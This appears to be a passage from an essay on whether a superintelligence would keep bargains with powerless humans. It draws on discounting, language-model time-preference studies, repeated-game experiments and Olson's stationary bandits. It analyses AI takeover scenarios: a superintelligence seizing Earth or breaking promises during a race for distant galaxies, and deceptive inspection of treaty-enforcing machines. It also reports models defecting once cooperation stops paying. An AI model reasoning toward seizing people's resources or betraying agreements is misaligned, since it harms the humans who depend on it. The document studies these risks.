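Market selection, described earlier, favours patience because patient owners save more and nobody can take their savings. At Hanson's frontier, saving doesn't secure an unclaimed star, because a faster settler can land there first. If settlers could buy enforceable claims to distant stars, a slow settler could keep its claim while a fast one went elsewhere, and selection would favour patience again.

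Ownership of a star system may be much more secure after settlers arrive. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably invade a settled system, because its owners could destroy its resources rather than surrender them. An advanced settler could therefore race for unclaimed stars and be patient with the ones it already held. Powerless humans have no such deterrent, so Earth could be an exception even though humans were there first.

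The loss from a delay also depends on how far away rivals are. Suppose a superintelligence expects to meet others that started a billion light years away on every side, and all of them expand at nearly the speed of light, so they meet about halfway. If it leaves a year late, its border is half a light year closer to home, which reduces its territory by about three parts in a billion. But an equal rival in the same solar system could use that year to take everything.

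| Situation | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| No rivals | About 0.2 parts in a billion |
| Rivals a billion light years away on every side | About 3 parts in a billion |
| A frontier colony in the example based on Hanson's model | 37 per cent |
| An equal rival in the same solar system | Possibly everything |

A superintelligence that had defeated every rival on Earth would therefore have little reason to hurry, even if it expected to meet aliens eventually. A world with several superintelligences would be more dangerous because they would have more reason to hurry, though competition between them might give people somewhere else to go, as in Thompson's market for theft.

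Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, and a strong advantage for defenders. If nothing else could prevent this, the chance that competition decides the future is at least the chance that all three conditions are absent. For example, if the first has a 50 per cent chance of being absent, and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of being absent given that those before it are absent, the risk is at least 12.5 per cent.

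Rivals might coordinate by jointly building machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament. Entrants had to write code that looked honest to expert inspectors but would accept a fake warhead as real. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material. Superintelligences might be better inspectors, but they would also be better at deception.

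The expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies in tens of billions of years, after which nobody in one group could attack another. This would protect whoever already held them, but far too late to help people whose planet somebody wants to use for the race to settle space.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

The Earth contains about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the Solar System's planets. Suppose a lone superintelligence wants to turn all the planets into probes and launch equipment, and its resources double every year. If it leaves the Earth alone and uses the rest, it falls a little over a day behind. At the yearly rate of loss Ord estimates, it loses less than a trillionth of the reachable universe in that time.

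The real delay would probably be longer, because the first factories would be on Earth and the system would have to limit their heat and pollution to keep people alive. If this added ten years, the system would lose two billionths of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, or about 40.

To leave the whole Solar System alone, a superintelligence would have to build its main launch site elsewhere. At half the speed of light, a probe would take over eight years to reach the nearest star. If the new colony then needed 30 years to grow, the superintelligence would lose about 150 galaxies. The Solar System itself is worth very little by comparison. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach, and giving up the Solar System for good would sacrifice no more than delaying the expansion by a fifth of a millisecond.

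These fractions are so small that even slight concern for people would be enough to make a system accept a short delay. If it gave humanity's survival a trillionth of the weight it gave everything else, it would wait one day. But the bargain is with a system that gives human welfare no weight. Such a system has no more reason to give up a trillionth of the universe than, in Yudkowsky's comparison, Bernard Arnault has to hand over $77.

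In absolute terms, the superintelligence loses more than 600 million stars to the day's delay. If it values every star equally, human cooperation must be worth more than those stars to make up for the delay. Greater patience doesn't reduce this loss, because a patient system counts the future output of the lost stars in full. Diminishing returns could make the loss matter less, since the last few hundred million stars would then add almost nothing to the value of what the system already had.

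A nearby rival gives a superintelligence far more reason to seize the Earth. Suppose two superintelligences each control half the mass of the other planets, and each can expect a share of the universe in proportion to the resources it puts into the race. If one of them seizes the Earth, its expected share rises from 50 to about 50.1 per cent, a gain of some 22 million galaxies. A lone superintelligence would gain only about a hundredth of a galaxy by getting the Earth's mass a day sooner. Human cooperation would therefore have to be worth over a billion times more to make keeping the promise worthwhile in the race than without a rival.

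The temptation to break the promise is greatest before the main launch. Once the probes are far enough away, nothing made from the Earth can catch up with them or help them win. The superintelligence might still want the planet for other purposes, but taking it would no longer help gain a share of distant galaxies. The superintelligence could therefore break its promise during the race even if it would keep the promise at other times, just as agreements between firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model can fail during a boom.

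The rivals could remove most of this temptation by agreeing that neither would touch the Earth. Each would keep its half of the universe and be delayed by only a day or so. Unlike humans, each could also punish the other for cheating, at least while both were still nearby. But they would gain slightly more by agreeing to divide the Earth, so they would protect it only if they valued human cooperation, or some other benefit of leaving people alone, more than avoiding that delay. As Sandberg warns, nobody can enforce coordination over such large distances, so the rivals would also have to agree on the rules before they launched and lost contact.

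## Measured time preferences of language models

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence's patience, but researchers have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. They mostly use questions that psychologists and economists designed for people. (In current reports on AI capabilities, "time horizon" usually means the length of task a model can finish, which is not patience.)

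### From choices to a discount rate

Each question offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) describes a widely used set of 27 such questions and gives a typical example, $80 today or $85 in 157 days. Waiting earns 6.25 per cent, or about 15 per cent a year, so someone who takes the $80 discounts money at a higher annual rate than that, and someone who waits discounts it at a lower one. Answers to the other questions narrow the range of possible rates.

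A researcher can ask a language model a hundred times whether it would take $1,000 now or a larger amount later, and vary the larger amount until the model chooses to wait in half its answers. Suppose a model values $1,000 now the same as $1,200 in one year, $1,600 in three years or $2,000 in five. Researchers usually try to fit one of two curves to such answers. The exponential curve, which the threshold formula assumes, values an amount A that arrives in n years at A/(1 + r)ⁿ. The hyperbolic curve values it at A/(1 + kn), where a higher k means less patience.

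| Delay | Amount the model values the same as $1,000 now | Exponential curve, r = 15 per cent | Hyperbolic curve, k = 0.2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,200 | $1,150 | $1,200 |
| 3 years | $1,600 | $1,521 | $1,600 |
| 5 years | $2,000 | $2,011 | $2,000 |

The hyperbolic curve fits exactly. The model's discount rate falls from 20 per cent in the first year to 1.8 per cent a year by year 50, so no exponential curve can fit exactly. After about 1,660 years the rate reaches 0.06 per cent, the highest at which trade is worthwhile in Salib and Goldstein's game with one exchange a year.

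Like the inconsistent agent described earlier, this model would have to bind its later self before its patience about the distant future could protect anyone. If it expected to seize everything next year, it would wait until then only if the annual flow was at least 17 per cent of G.

### The rates researchers have found

Early studies found language models extremely impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to see whether they could stand in for people in market research. The models chose between 1,000 tokens, an imaginary currency, in one month and a larger number between one and 36 months after that. The larger number was based on one of seven annual interest rates, from 5 to 200 per cent. Goli and Singh asked in 22 languages. They also alternated the order of the options, because models tend to favour whichever comes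 first.

GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22 per cent of the time, and a higher interest rate made no difference, so its answers don't correspond to any discount rate. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but chose to wait only 16 per cent of the time, and its fitted discount rate was around 200 per cent a year. For questions asked in English with rewards in US dollars, GPT-4's rate was 119 per cent, compared with 4 to 30 per cent in earlier studies of people. Goli and Singh write the discount rate as δ, the symbol used here for the discount factor.

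Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, extended the delays to 50 years. They asked nine models to choose between $1,000 later and a smaller sum now. Six failed a basic competence test, including four that sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive amount later. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted the future more steeply than people do. A system with an annual discount rate of 0.06 per cent would want at least about $970 today in place of $1,000 in 50 years.

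Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the 27 questions to small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and found that they discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. That is still steep, because people look very impatient on this questionnaire. Their average k is about 0.013 per day, which means that they would want about $575 in a year to give up $100 today. A model with an eighth of that k would still choose $100 today over anything less than $159 in a year, a discount rate of 59 per cent over the first year.

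GPT-4, with a discount rate of 119 per cent, therefore counted as less patient than people, while a Qwen3 model with a rate of 59 per cent or above counted as more patient. The two human benchmarks differ far more than the models do. One likely reason is that the questionnaire uses small sums, which people discount more steeply than large ones.

The next table gives the smallest annual flow that would keep the bargain at each of these rates, assuming that p is zero and the first-year rate applies every year.

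| Who answered | Discount rate over the first year | Annual flow needed, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, choosing between tokens | 172 to 221 per cent | 63 to 69 per cent |
| GPT-4, explaining its reasoning first | 121 to 147 per cent | 55 to 60 per cent |
| GPT-4, choosing between US dollars | 119 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Qwen3, at an eighth of the human k | 59 per cent | 37 per cent |
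| People, choosing between Danish kroner | 25 to 28 per cent | 20 to 22 per cent |
| People, answering the 27 questions | About 475 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Limit in Salib and Goldstein's game with one exchange a year | 0.06 per cent | 0.06 per cent |

Even the lowest discount rate measured for a model is about 1,000 times the limit in the last row. A superintelligence that discounted the bargain this way would seize everything unless humans gave it more than a third of G every year.

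Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Utility Engineering* that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, which fit larger models better than smaller ones, while an exponential curve fit larger models worse.

A hyperbolic discount curve puts more weight on the distant future than an exponential curve that starts at the same discount rate. But it can start at any rate, so its shape alone doesn't show that a model is patient. With a discount parameter k of 20 per year, a model would want $21,000 in a year to give up $1,000 today. Mazeika and colleagues also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the trend they found covers only the models that did.

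### Why these tests could miss a very patient model

The questions are too coarse to identify a system patient enough for the more demanding bargains. A system with a discount rate of 0.06 per cent would wait three extra years for 1,002 tokens instead of 1,000, but the smallest reward Goli and Singh offered for that wait was 1,157. If a model always waited, we could conclude only that its discount rate was below 5 per cent. That is low enough if the annual flow is 5 per cent of G, but if the flow is 0.1 per cent of G, the rate must be far lower.

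In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models about sums of around 20 cents and delays of a few weeks. Their test has an even lower ceiling, since the highest discount factor a model could show was 0.95. If that factor covers four weeks, it is equivalent to a discount rate of about 95 per cent a year, so a perfectly patient model would get the same score as a very impatient one.

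Money also makes pure time preference hard to measure, because even a perfectly patient person would rather have money sooner if they can invest it. Other investments came up often in GPT-4's written explanations, and risk came up more as the delay got longer. A better test would offer something that can't earn interest, such as lives saved, and would include delays of centuries with very small rewards for waiting.

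A model may also ignore the future for reasons other than impatience. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates discounting from limited planning, in which an agent doesn't consider distant consequences at all. It also allows for random errors and a tendency to repeat the previous action. A model that looked only one step ahead would seem extremely impatient even if its goals had no deadline. A more capable successor that planned further ahead could behave much more patiently even if it valued the same things.

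### How easily the answers change

When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, it chose to wait 34.5 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as when they didn't. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that such reasoning also made a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more patient, but made one with four billion more biased towards the present.

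GPT-4's patience also varied with the language of the question. It chose to wait 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 5 per cent in Russian. It was somewhat more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe future events in the present tense. Other researchers have found the same pattern in people who speak these languages.

Some models change their answers a great deal when told to play a role. In Mazyaki and colleagues' study, the scores of DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini varied across nearly the whole possible range depending on whether the prompt told them to be future-oriented or present-oriented. They chose patiently when playing finance ministers and impatiently when playing people living through a disaster. When told to act as an AI, they chose as if they cared about the future. Most other models changed their answers much less. GPT-4o sometimes became less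 patient when told to think of the future, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

Researchers can also change a model's preferences without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the parts of a Qwen3 model most involved in choices between the short and long term, then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it answered. This multiplied the odds of it favouring the long-term option by about 3.4. If the method worked on much more capable systems, developers could use it to make them more patient, but anyone with access to such a system could reverse the change.

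Models' patience is no steadier when it is inferred from a series of decisions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) had models accept or reject successive job offers. A patient job-seeker turns down more poor offers in the hope of a better one, so the choices imply a discount factor. These choices were harder to explain by any consistent set of preferences than the models' choices about sharing money, and the preferences inferred from them were more fragile.

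*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tried to put models into different emotional states before offering them sums of up to $85. In the "sad" condition, several models did not consistently become more willing to wait when waiting paid more. If a model's answers don't depend on the reward, they can't be used to measure how much it values the future.

Newer models seem better at reasoning about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small Qwen3 model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models, chose correctly at least 95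 per cent of the time.

This test measures whether a model can take a deadline into account, not whether it is patient. The discount rates above also don't show whether newer models are more patient, because the Qwen3 models answered different questions from GPT-4 and are much smaller than today's leading models.

### Whose preferences these are

A language model may answer by predicting what a person would say. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to assume it was a survey participant, and its explanations often mentioned urgent needs, although it had no expenses. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* also finds that models respond to the wording of choices between sooner and later outcomes much as people do.

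More capable models may imitate human preferences better. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did. This makes it harder to tell whether a model's apparent patience is its own or that of the people who wrote its training text.

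A model's advice is also poor evidence about its own goals. An assistant that tells a pensioner to take the money now may do so because that is best for the pensioner. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated risk differently when it played an elderly person than when it advised one. They didn't repeat this comparison for choices over time, but there is no obvious reason why the difference between playing and advising would matter only for risk.

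*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) finds that imaginary rewards give the same results as real ones in people, so the lack of real payment is probably not the main problem with measuring a model's time preferences. People can imagine what they would do with the money because they have spent money before, but a chatbot has no comparable experience, and it is unclear what receiving $1,000 would mean for it.

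Choices that affect what a model does next may be more informative. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models choose between questions and tasks, and found that they shared many preferences, including a dislike of tedious work. It also cites Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values models state and how they act. A similar test of patience could let a model choose between doing one task it likes now and doing several later, though it would cover only hours or days.

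The measured rates are therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would be impatient. They would be more relevant if it were developed from a language model and kept the tendencies it learned from human text. But developers might train it mainly on long projects, or build it in some other way, and its goals could then have little to do with how a chatbot answers questions about money.

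## Repeated-game experiments with people and language models

Whether a bargain is worth keeping depends on what the other side will do as well as on patience. A game in which two players can cheat each other over many rounds therefore tests the threshold formula better than a choice between $80 today and $85 later, which involves nobody else. Economists have run such games with people for decades, and researchers now run them with language models too.

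### How a laboratory game stands in for an endless one

In repeated-game experiments, a computer decides at random after each round whether there will be another, and everyone knows the odds. Experimenters use this method because they cannot keep people playing forever or choose how patient they are. A session lasts about an hour, so players have no reason to prefer points from the first round to points from the tenth. A 75 per cent chance of another round therefore acts as a discount factor of 0.75.

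This method varies the chance that the game ends rather than the players' patience, and people may not treat the two alike. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of adding discounting to a game. At the same overall discount rate, people defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected a longer interaction.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students at New York University play repeated games with random endings. In each round, two students chose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. A student who cheated a cooperator got 50 points (G). If both cheated, each got 25 (p), and if both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48 (c), depending on the session. The chance of another round was either 50 or 75 per cent. Students changed partners after each game and played between 23 and 77 games, so they had time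 to learn.

When c was 32, the patience threshold was 18/25, or 0.72. A 50 per cent chance of another round was below that, so cheating was the better choice, and students learned this. At first, 29 per cent of them cooperated in the opening round of a game, but after about 110 rounds of practice only 5.5 per cent did.

The threshold was much less accurate at predicting when people would cooperate. In the five conditions where the chance of another round exceeded it, cooperation rose only from 39 to 50 per cent over the same period. In one of them, with c at 40, students cooperated in 19 per cent of opening rounds, even though the chance of another round was 50 per cent and the threshold was 40 per cent.

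### The risk-dominance threshold

The patience threshold assumes that the other player is certain to play grim trigger. A player who isn't sure of this must also consider the payoff, b, for a round in which they cooperate and the other player cheats. In this experiment, b was 12.

Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to cheat in every round. Playing grim trigger brings c/(1 − δ) if the other does the same, and b + δp/(1 − δ) if the other always cheats. Always cheating brings G + δp/(1 − δ) against grim trigger and p/(1 − δ) against another cheat. Since the two cases are equally likely, grim trigger is at least as good when its two payoffs add up to at least as much as the other two. Multiplying everything by 1 − δ and cancelling δp from both sides gives

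c + (1 − δ)b ≥ (1 − δ)G + p,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (G − c + p − b)/(G − b).

Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when δ meets this condition. The risk-dominance threshold is higher than δ* whenever b is below p. In Maor and Solan's game, the threshold is 1/2, the same value they reached by assuming a slight doubt about the other player's discount factor.

The next table compares both thresholds with the students' behavior. It also shows how confident a player must be that the other will play grim trigger before cooperating becomes worthwhile.

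| Chance of another round | c | Patience threshold δ* | Risk-dominance threshold | Confidence needed | Cooperation in opening rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | None is enough | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81 per cent | 26 per cent |
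| 75 per cent | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16 per cent | 85 per cent |

People generally cooperated more when they needed less confidence, although those who needed 81 per cent cooperated slightly more than those who needed 72 per cent. With experience, cooperation fell from 31 to 22 per cent in the two conditions between the thresholds and rose from 47 to 71 per cent in the three above both. But cooperation still fell between the first game and the last in three of the nine sessions above both thresholds, where it was risk-dominant.

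Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; published in a journal in 2018), pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 people. By their seventh game, people cooperated in the opening round an average of 56 per cent of the time where cooperation was risk-dominant and 16 per cent where it wasn't. Cooperation was high only in games well above the risk-dominance threshold.

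Two of the pooled experiments gave players a seven-in-eight chance of another round, which was above both thresholds in each experiment. In one, a cooperator who was cheated lost a third of what a round of mutual cooperation was worth, and 86 per cent of players cooperated. In the other, a cheated cooperator lost three and a half times as much, and only about a third of players cooperated. The temptation to cheat was also slightly larger in the second experiment, but the patience threshold was only 0.33.

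A superintelligence dealing with powerless humans would lose much less from misplaced trust. If it keeps its promise for a year and people refuse to work, it loses whatever it paid them but can still seize everything the next year. Suppose G is 100, c is 1, p is zero and it loses 1 in such a year, so b is −1. The risk-dominance threshold is then 100/101, and the highest discount rate at which it keeps the bargain is 1 per cent, compared with 1.01 per cent if it had no doubt that people would work.

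The humans bear nearly all the risk, because they could lose the Earth if they hand control to a superintelligence that breaks its promises. The experiments suggest that people in this position would often refuse a bargain that the other side would have kept.

### How people learn and how they punish

The chance of another round affects cooperation much more once people have experience with the game. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random endings and had subjects play one game under each set of conditions. Raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent raised cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same change would raise cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first game and 61 points in the fifteenth.

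People also respond to luck that doesn't change the odds in their next game. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had opened with cooperation, and six points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five.

Some people may cooperate for reasons the formula leaves out. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robots, finds that cognitive differences predict how close players come to the best strategy, while other personal differences predict a lasting bias towards cooperation. A superintelligence without this bias could cooperate less than people do below the threshold, and more reliably above it because it would make fewer mistakes.

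Grim trigger is only one way people respond to cheating. In the 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette could explain 80 per cent of experienced players' choices with two strategies, always cheating and tit-for-tat. Other experiments have found more players using grim trigger, with estimates as high as 43 per cent.

The difference matters because tit-for-tat resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does. In these games, one round of refusal can cancel much of what a cheat gained. But if human cooperation were worth 1 per cent of G a year, refusing to cooperate for a year would cancel only about 1 per cent of the gain from cheating.

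### When everyone knows the last round

Backward induction predicts that players will never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with random and fixed endings but the same expected length. People cooperated more when the ending was random, so they were responding to the uncertain future and not just to the number of rounds.

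When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, 56 per cent of players correctly said that a game would last four rounds on average. The average guess was 3.81 rounds.

When a game has a fixed number of rounds, people usually cooperate for a while and then stop. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier data with a new experiment to explain why studies had disagreed about the effect of experience. The details of the game strongly affected how much people cooperated at first, which backward induction doesn't predict. But as players gained experience, they began defecting earlier in each game.

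Suppose most players in a ten-round game cheat in round ten. Someone who has seen this a few times has a reason to cheat in round nine, and players who meet that person learn to cheat in round eight. People therefore seem to discover backward induction one step at a time, starting from the end of the game. The 2016 version of the paper used simulations of this learning to study what slows the unravelling.

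In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' predictions were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to change differently over the course of a game depending on whether the last round was known.

An uncertain ending does not increase cooperation in every experiment. Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace reported in 2012 that average cooperation was the same with known and uncertain endings. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey that each subject in that experiment played only one repeated game and had no chance to learn. They also mention an experiment on contributions to a shared fund, where uncertain endings did not raise contributions overall but made them fall less between the first round and the last.

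Humans would stop being useful only once, so their situation would be more like the first game in an experiment than the fifteenth. People might therefore keep working until shortly before the end, as inexperienced players often do. A superintelligence would need no practice, so it could choose when to break the bargain, as in the stopping problem described earlier.

### Language models and the chance of another round

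In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with two copies of every player, 24 in all, and had five phases. After each phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The researchers showed the models the payoffs, the chance that the game would end and the moves so far, and told them to maximise their total score.

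With c = 3, G = 5, p = 1 and b = 0, the patience threshold is 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.6. The tournaments used three probabilities of another round, one well above both thresholds, one slightly lower but still above both, and one well below both.

| Model | 90 per cent chance of another round | 75 per cent | 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63 per cent cooperation | 47 per cent | Not tested |
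| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 per cent | 77 per cent | 2 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 per cent | 80 per cent | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 per cent | 87 per cent | 96 per cent |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts, cooperating most of the time when the future was worth enough and almost never when it wasn't. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when the future was worth least. In that tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini held 16 of the 24 places by the fifth.

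These figures have a large margin of error because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. A player's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents, and the mix of opponents changed as some players died out. All the models are small and far behind today's best systems.

Even Gemini did badly against grim trigger, the strategy on which the threshold formula relies. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 22 points per match, while steady cooperation would have brought it about 29 on average. Grim trigger never cheats first, so Gemini must have started every breakdown. It had enough reason to cooperate, but either didn't recognise its opponent's strategy or didn't work out how much it would lose by cheating.

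Gemini's written reasoning contains a similar mistake. In one match, it gave the 25 per cent chance of the game ending after each round as a reason to take points quickly. Cooperating would have been the better choice, because its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Gemini described this opponent as likely to defect, although tit-for-tat players defect only in reply to a defection.

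The chance of another round has also had little effect on other models. According to *Playing Against the Machine*, Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 didn't respond to changes in this chance and seldom cooperated again after its partner defected even once. In another experiment, two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates that hardly changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperation. Algorithms that learned the game by trial and error did respond to both, much as people do, but cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

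If a model cooperates whatever the odds, the threshold formula doesn't explain its behaviour. It may have learned from human text that cooperation is the right answer, or its developers may have trained it to be agreeable. Such unconditional cooperation could protect people better than patience would if a superintelligence inherited it. But a successor that had learned to calculate whether cooperation was worthwhile could behave more like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped cooperating when it no longer benefited from doing so.

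### When people play against an AI

*Playing Against the Machine*, by Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos, tested 234 people in the game with payoffs of 30, 37 and 17 described earlier. Most played against GPT-5.2, and the rest against each other. Each person played seven games, with an 80 per cent chance after every round that the game would continue. With b at zero, the risk-dominance threshold is 24/37, or 0.65, which is below 0.8, so cooperation passed both tests. Cooperating was worthwhile for a player who was at least 27 per cent confident that the other would cooperate.

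GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game. But people who couldn't talk to it cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds, and about 40 per cent of them seemed to follow a strategy of always defecting. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of these games, and the human defected first in almost every case.

One conversation before each game raised human cooperation to 84 per cent, and talking before every round raised it only to 85 per cent. When people talked before every round with another person instead of the AI, they cooperated 76 per cent of the time, although by the last three games the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

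People punished defection much less reliably than GPT-5.2 did. Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection, and in most cases kept punishing until the game ended. People punished between 32 and 72 per cent of defections, depending on the treatment, and kept it up for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Players who could talk before every round kept almost all their promises to cooperate but carried out only half their threats to punish.

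How reliably players punish cheating matters even with such small stakes. Suppose a player gains 7 by cheating, and the other refuses to cooperate for one round before both resume cooperating. The cheat loses 13 if that round takes place, or 10.4 on average, which is more than the gain. If the other player punishes only half the time, the average loss falls to 5.2, and the cheat comes out ahead. A superintelligence that had studied human behaviour might reasonably doubt that people would keep refusing to work for it for 99 years.

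The AI's conduct was encouraging, but we can infer little about its patience from the results. The researchers kept the chance of another round at 0.8, which is high enough that a purely calculating player could have cooperated too. The people also played for real money, earning £14.89 on average, while GPT-5.2 had only points at stake and gave up at most a few of them by keeping its word.

### Patience without foresight

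An AI that values the future may still fail to take it into account. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares AI agents that predict only their opponents' next move with agents that infer their opponents' whole strategy and plan ahead.

Kang proves that, under certain conditions, short-sighted agents end up close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection, however high the agents' discount factors are. Agents that plan ahead end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Simulations in which copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five games supported these predictions.

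The result for agents that plan ahead does not guarantee cooperation, because endless defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes that each agent initially assigns some probability to what its opponents will actually do. Humans who expected a superintelligence to betray them, and a superintelligence that expected them to resist, could therefore learn from experience and still settle into distrust.

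### Players who cannot hit back

Nearly all these games are between equals, since either player can cut the other's income by cheating. They are a fair test of whether the prospect of future dealings encourages cooperation, but not of whether it protects someone who is powerless.

Repeated trust games resemble the bargain over the Earth more closely. In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money, which then grows, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. If the second player keeps everything, the first can only refuse to hand over more in the next round. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette describes an experiment by Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim in which people played 50 repeated trust games. In the last ten games, first players trusted more and second players were more trustworthy when they didn't know which round would be the last than when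 they did.

This suggests that a weaker party can make a stronger one behave well just by refusing to trust it again. But the second player could take only what the first had just handed over, while a superintelligence could take everything people owned.

The temptations in the prisoner's dilemma experiments are also small. In the pooled data, the gain from cheating is never more than about 2.6 times what the cheat then loses each round, which gives a patience threshold of at most 0.72. If human cooperation were worth 1 per cent of G a year, the gain would be 99 times the yearly loss. No experiment in the survey tests whether people, let alone AI systems, would resist a temptation that large for the sake of a long enough future.

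None of the experiments discussed here lets one player seize the other's property and go on earning from it, but such an experiment would be easy to run. The stronger player could receive 10 points a round from the weaker one's work, or take 50 points at once and end the work for good. Sparing the weaker player would earn more only if the chance of another round were above 0.8. If the seized property also brought in 5 points in every later round, that threshold would rise to 0.89, and if it brought in 10, seizing it would earn more however likely another round was. Researchers could vary that income and the chance of another round separately to test whether an AI system spares a powerless partner because it expects to gain more over later rounds, or would do so anyway.

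## Rulers, treaties and time horizons in the historical record

Rulers and states have faced far larger temptations than any experimenter could offer, often when dealing with people too weak to resist. If patience protects the weak, rulers and states that expect a long future should seize less from them than those that expect a short one.

### Bandits who settle down

The classic argument that they do comes from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) by Mancur Olson, whose work on autocrats Thompson draws on. Olson got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money every year and the bandits soon moved on.

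A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then have little reason to produce more than they need. A "stationary bandit", who stays and keeps other thieves out, can collect more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce. He also gains by making them more productive. If he takes a third of all income in tax, he profits from spending £1 on keeping order whenever this raises the country's income by more than £3.

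Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The ruler still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue.

Whether a ruler seizes property depends on how long he expects to rule. By Olson's reasoning, he gains by confiscating any asset that will bring in less tax during the rest of his reign than it is worth today. Suppose an estate is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects ten more years in power would collect 50, so he seizes the estate, while one who expects 30 more years would collect 150, so he leaves it alone. The tax is the cooperation flow (c), the value of the estate is the one-time gain (G), and the end of the reign takes the place of discounting.

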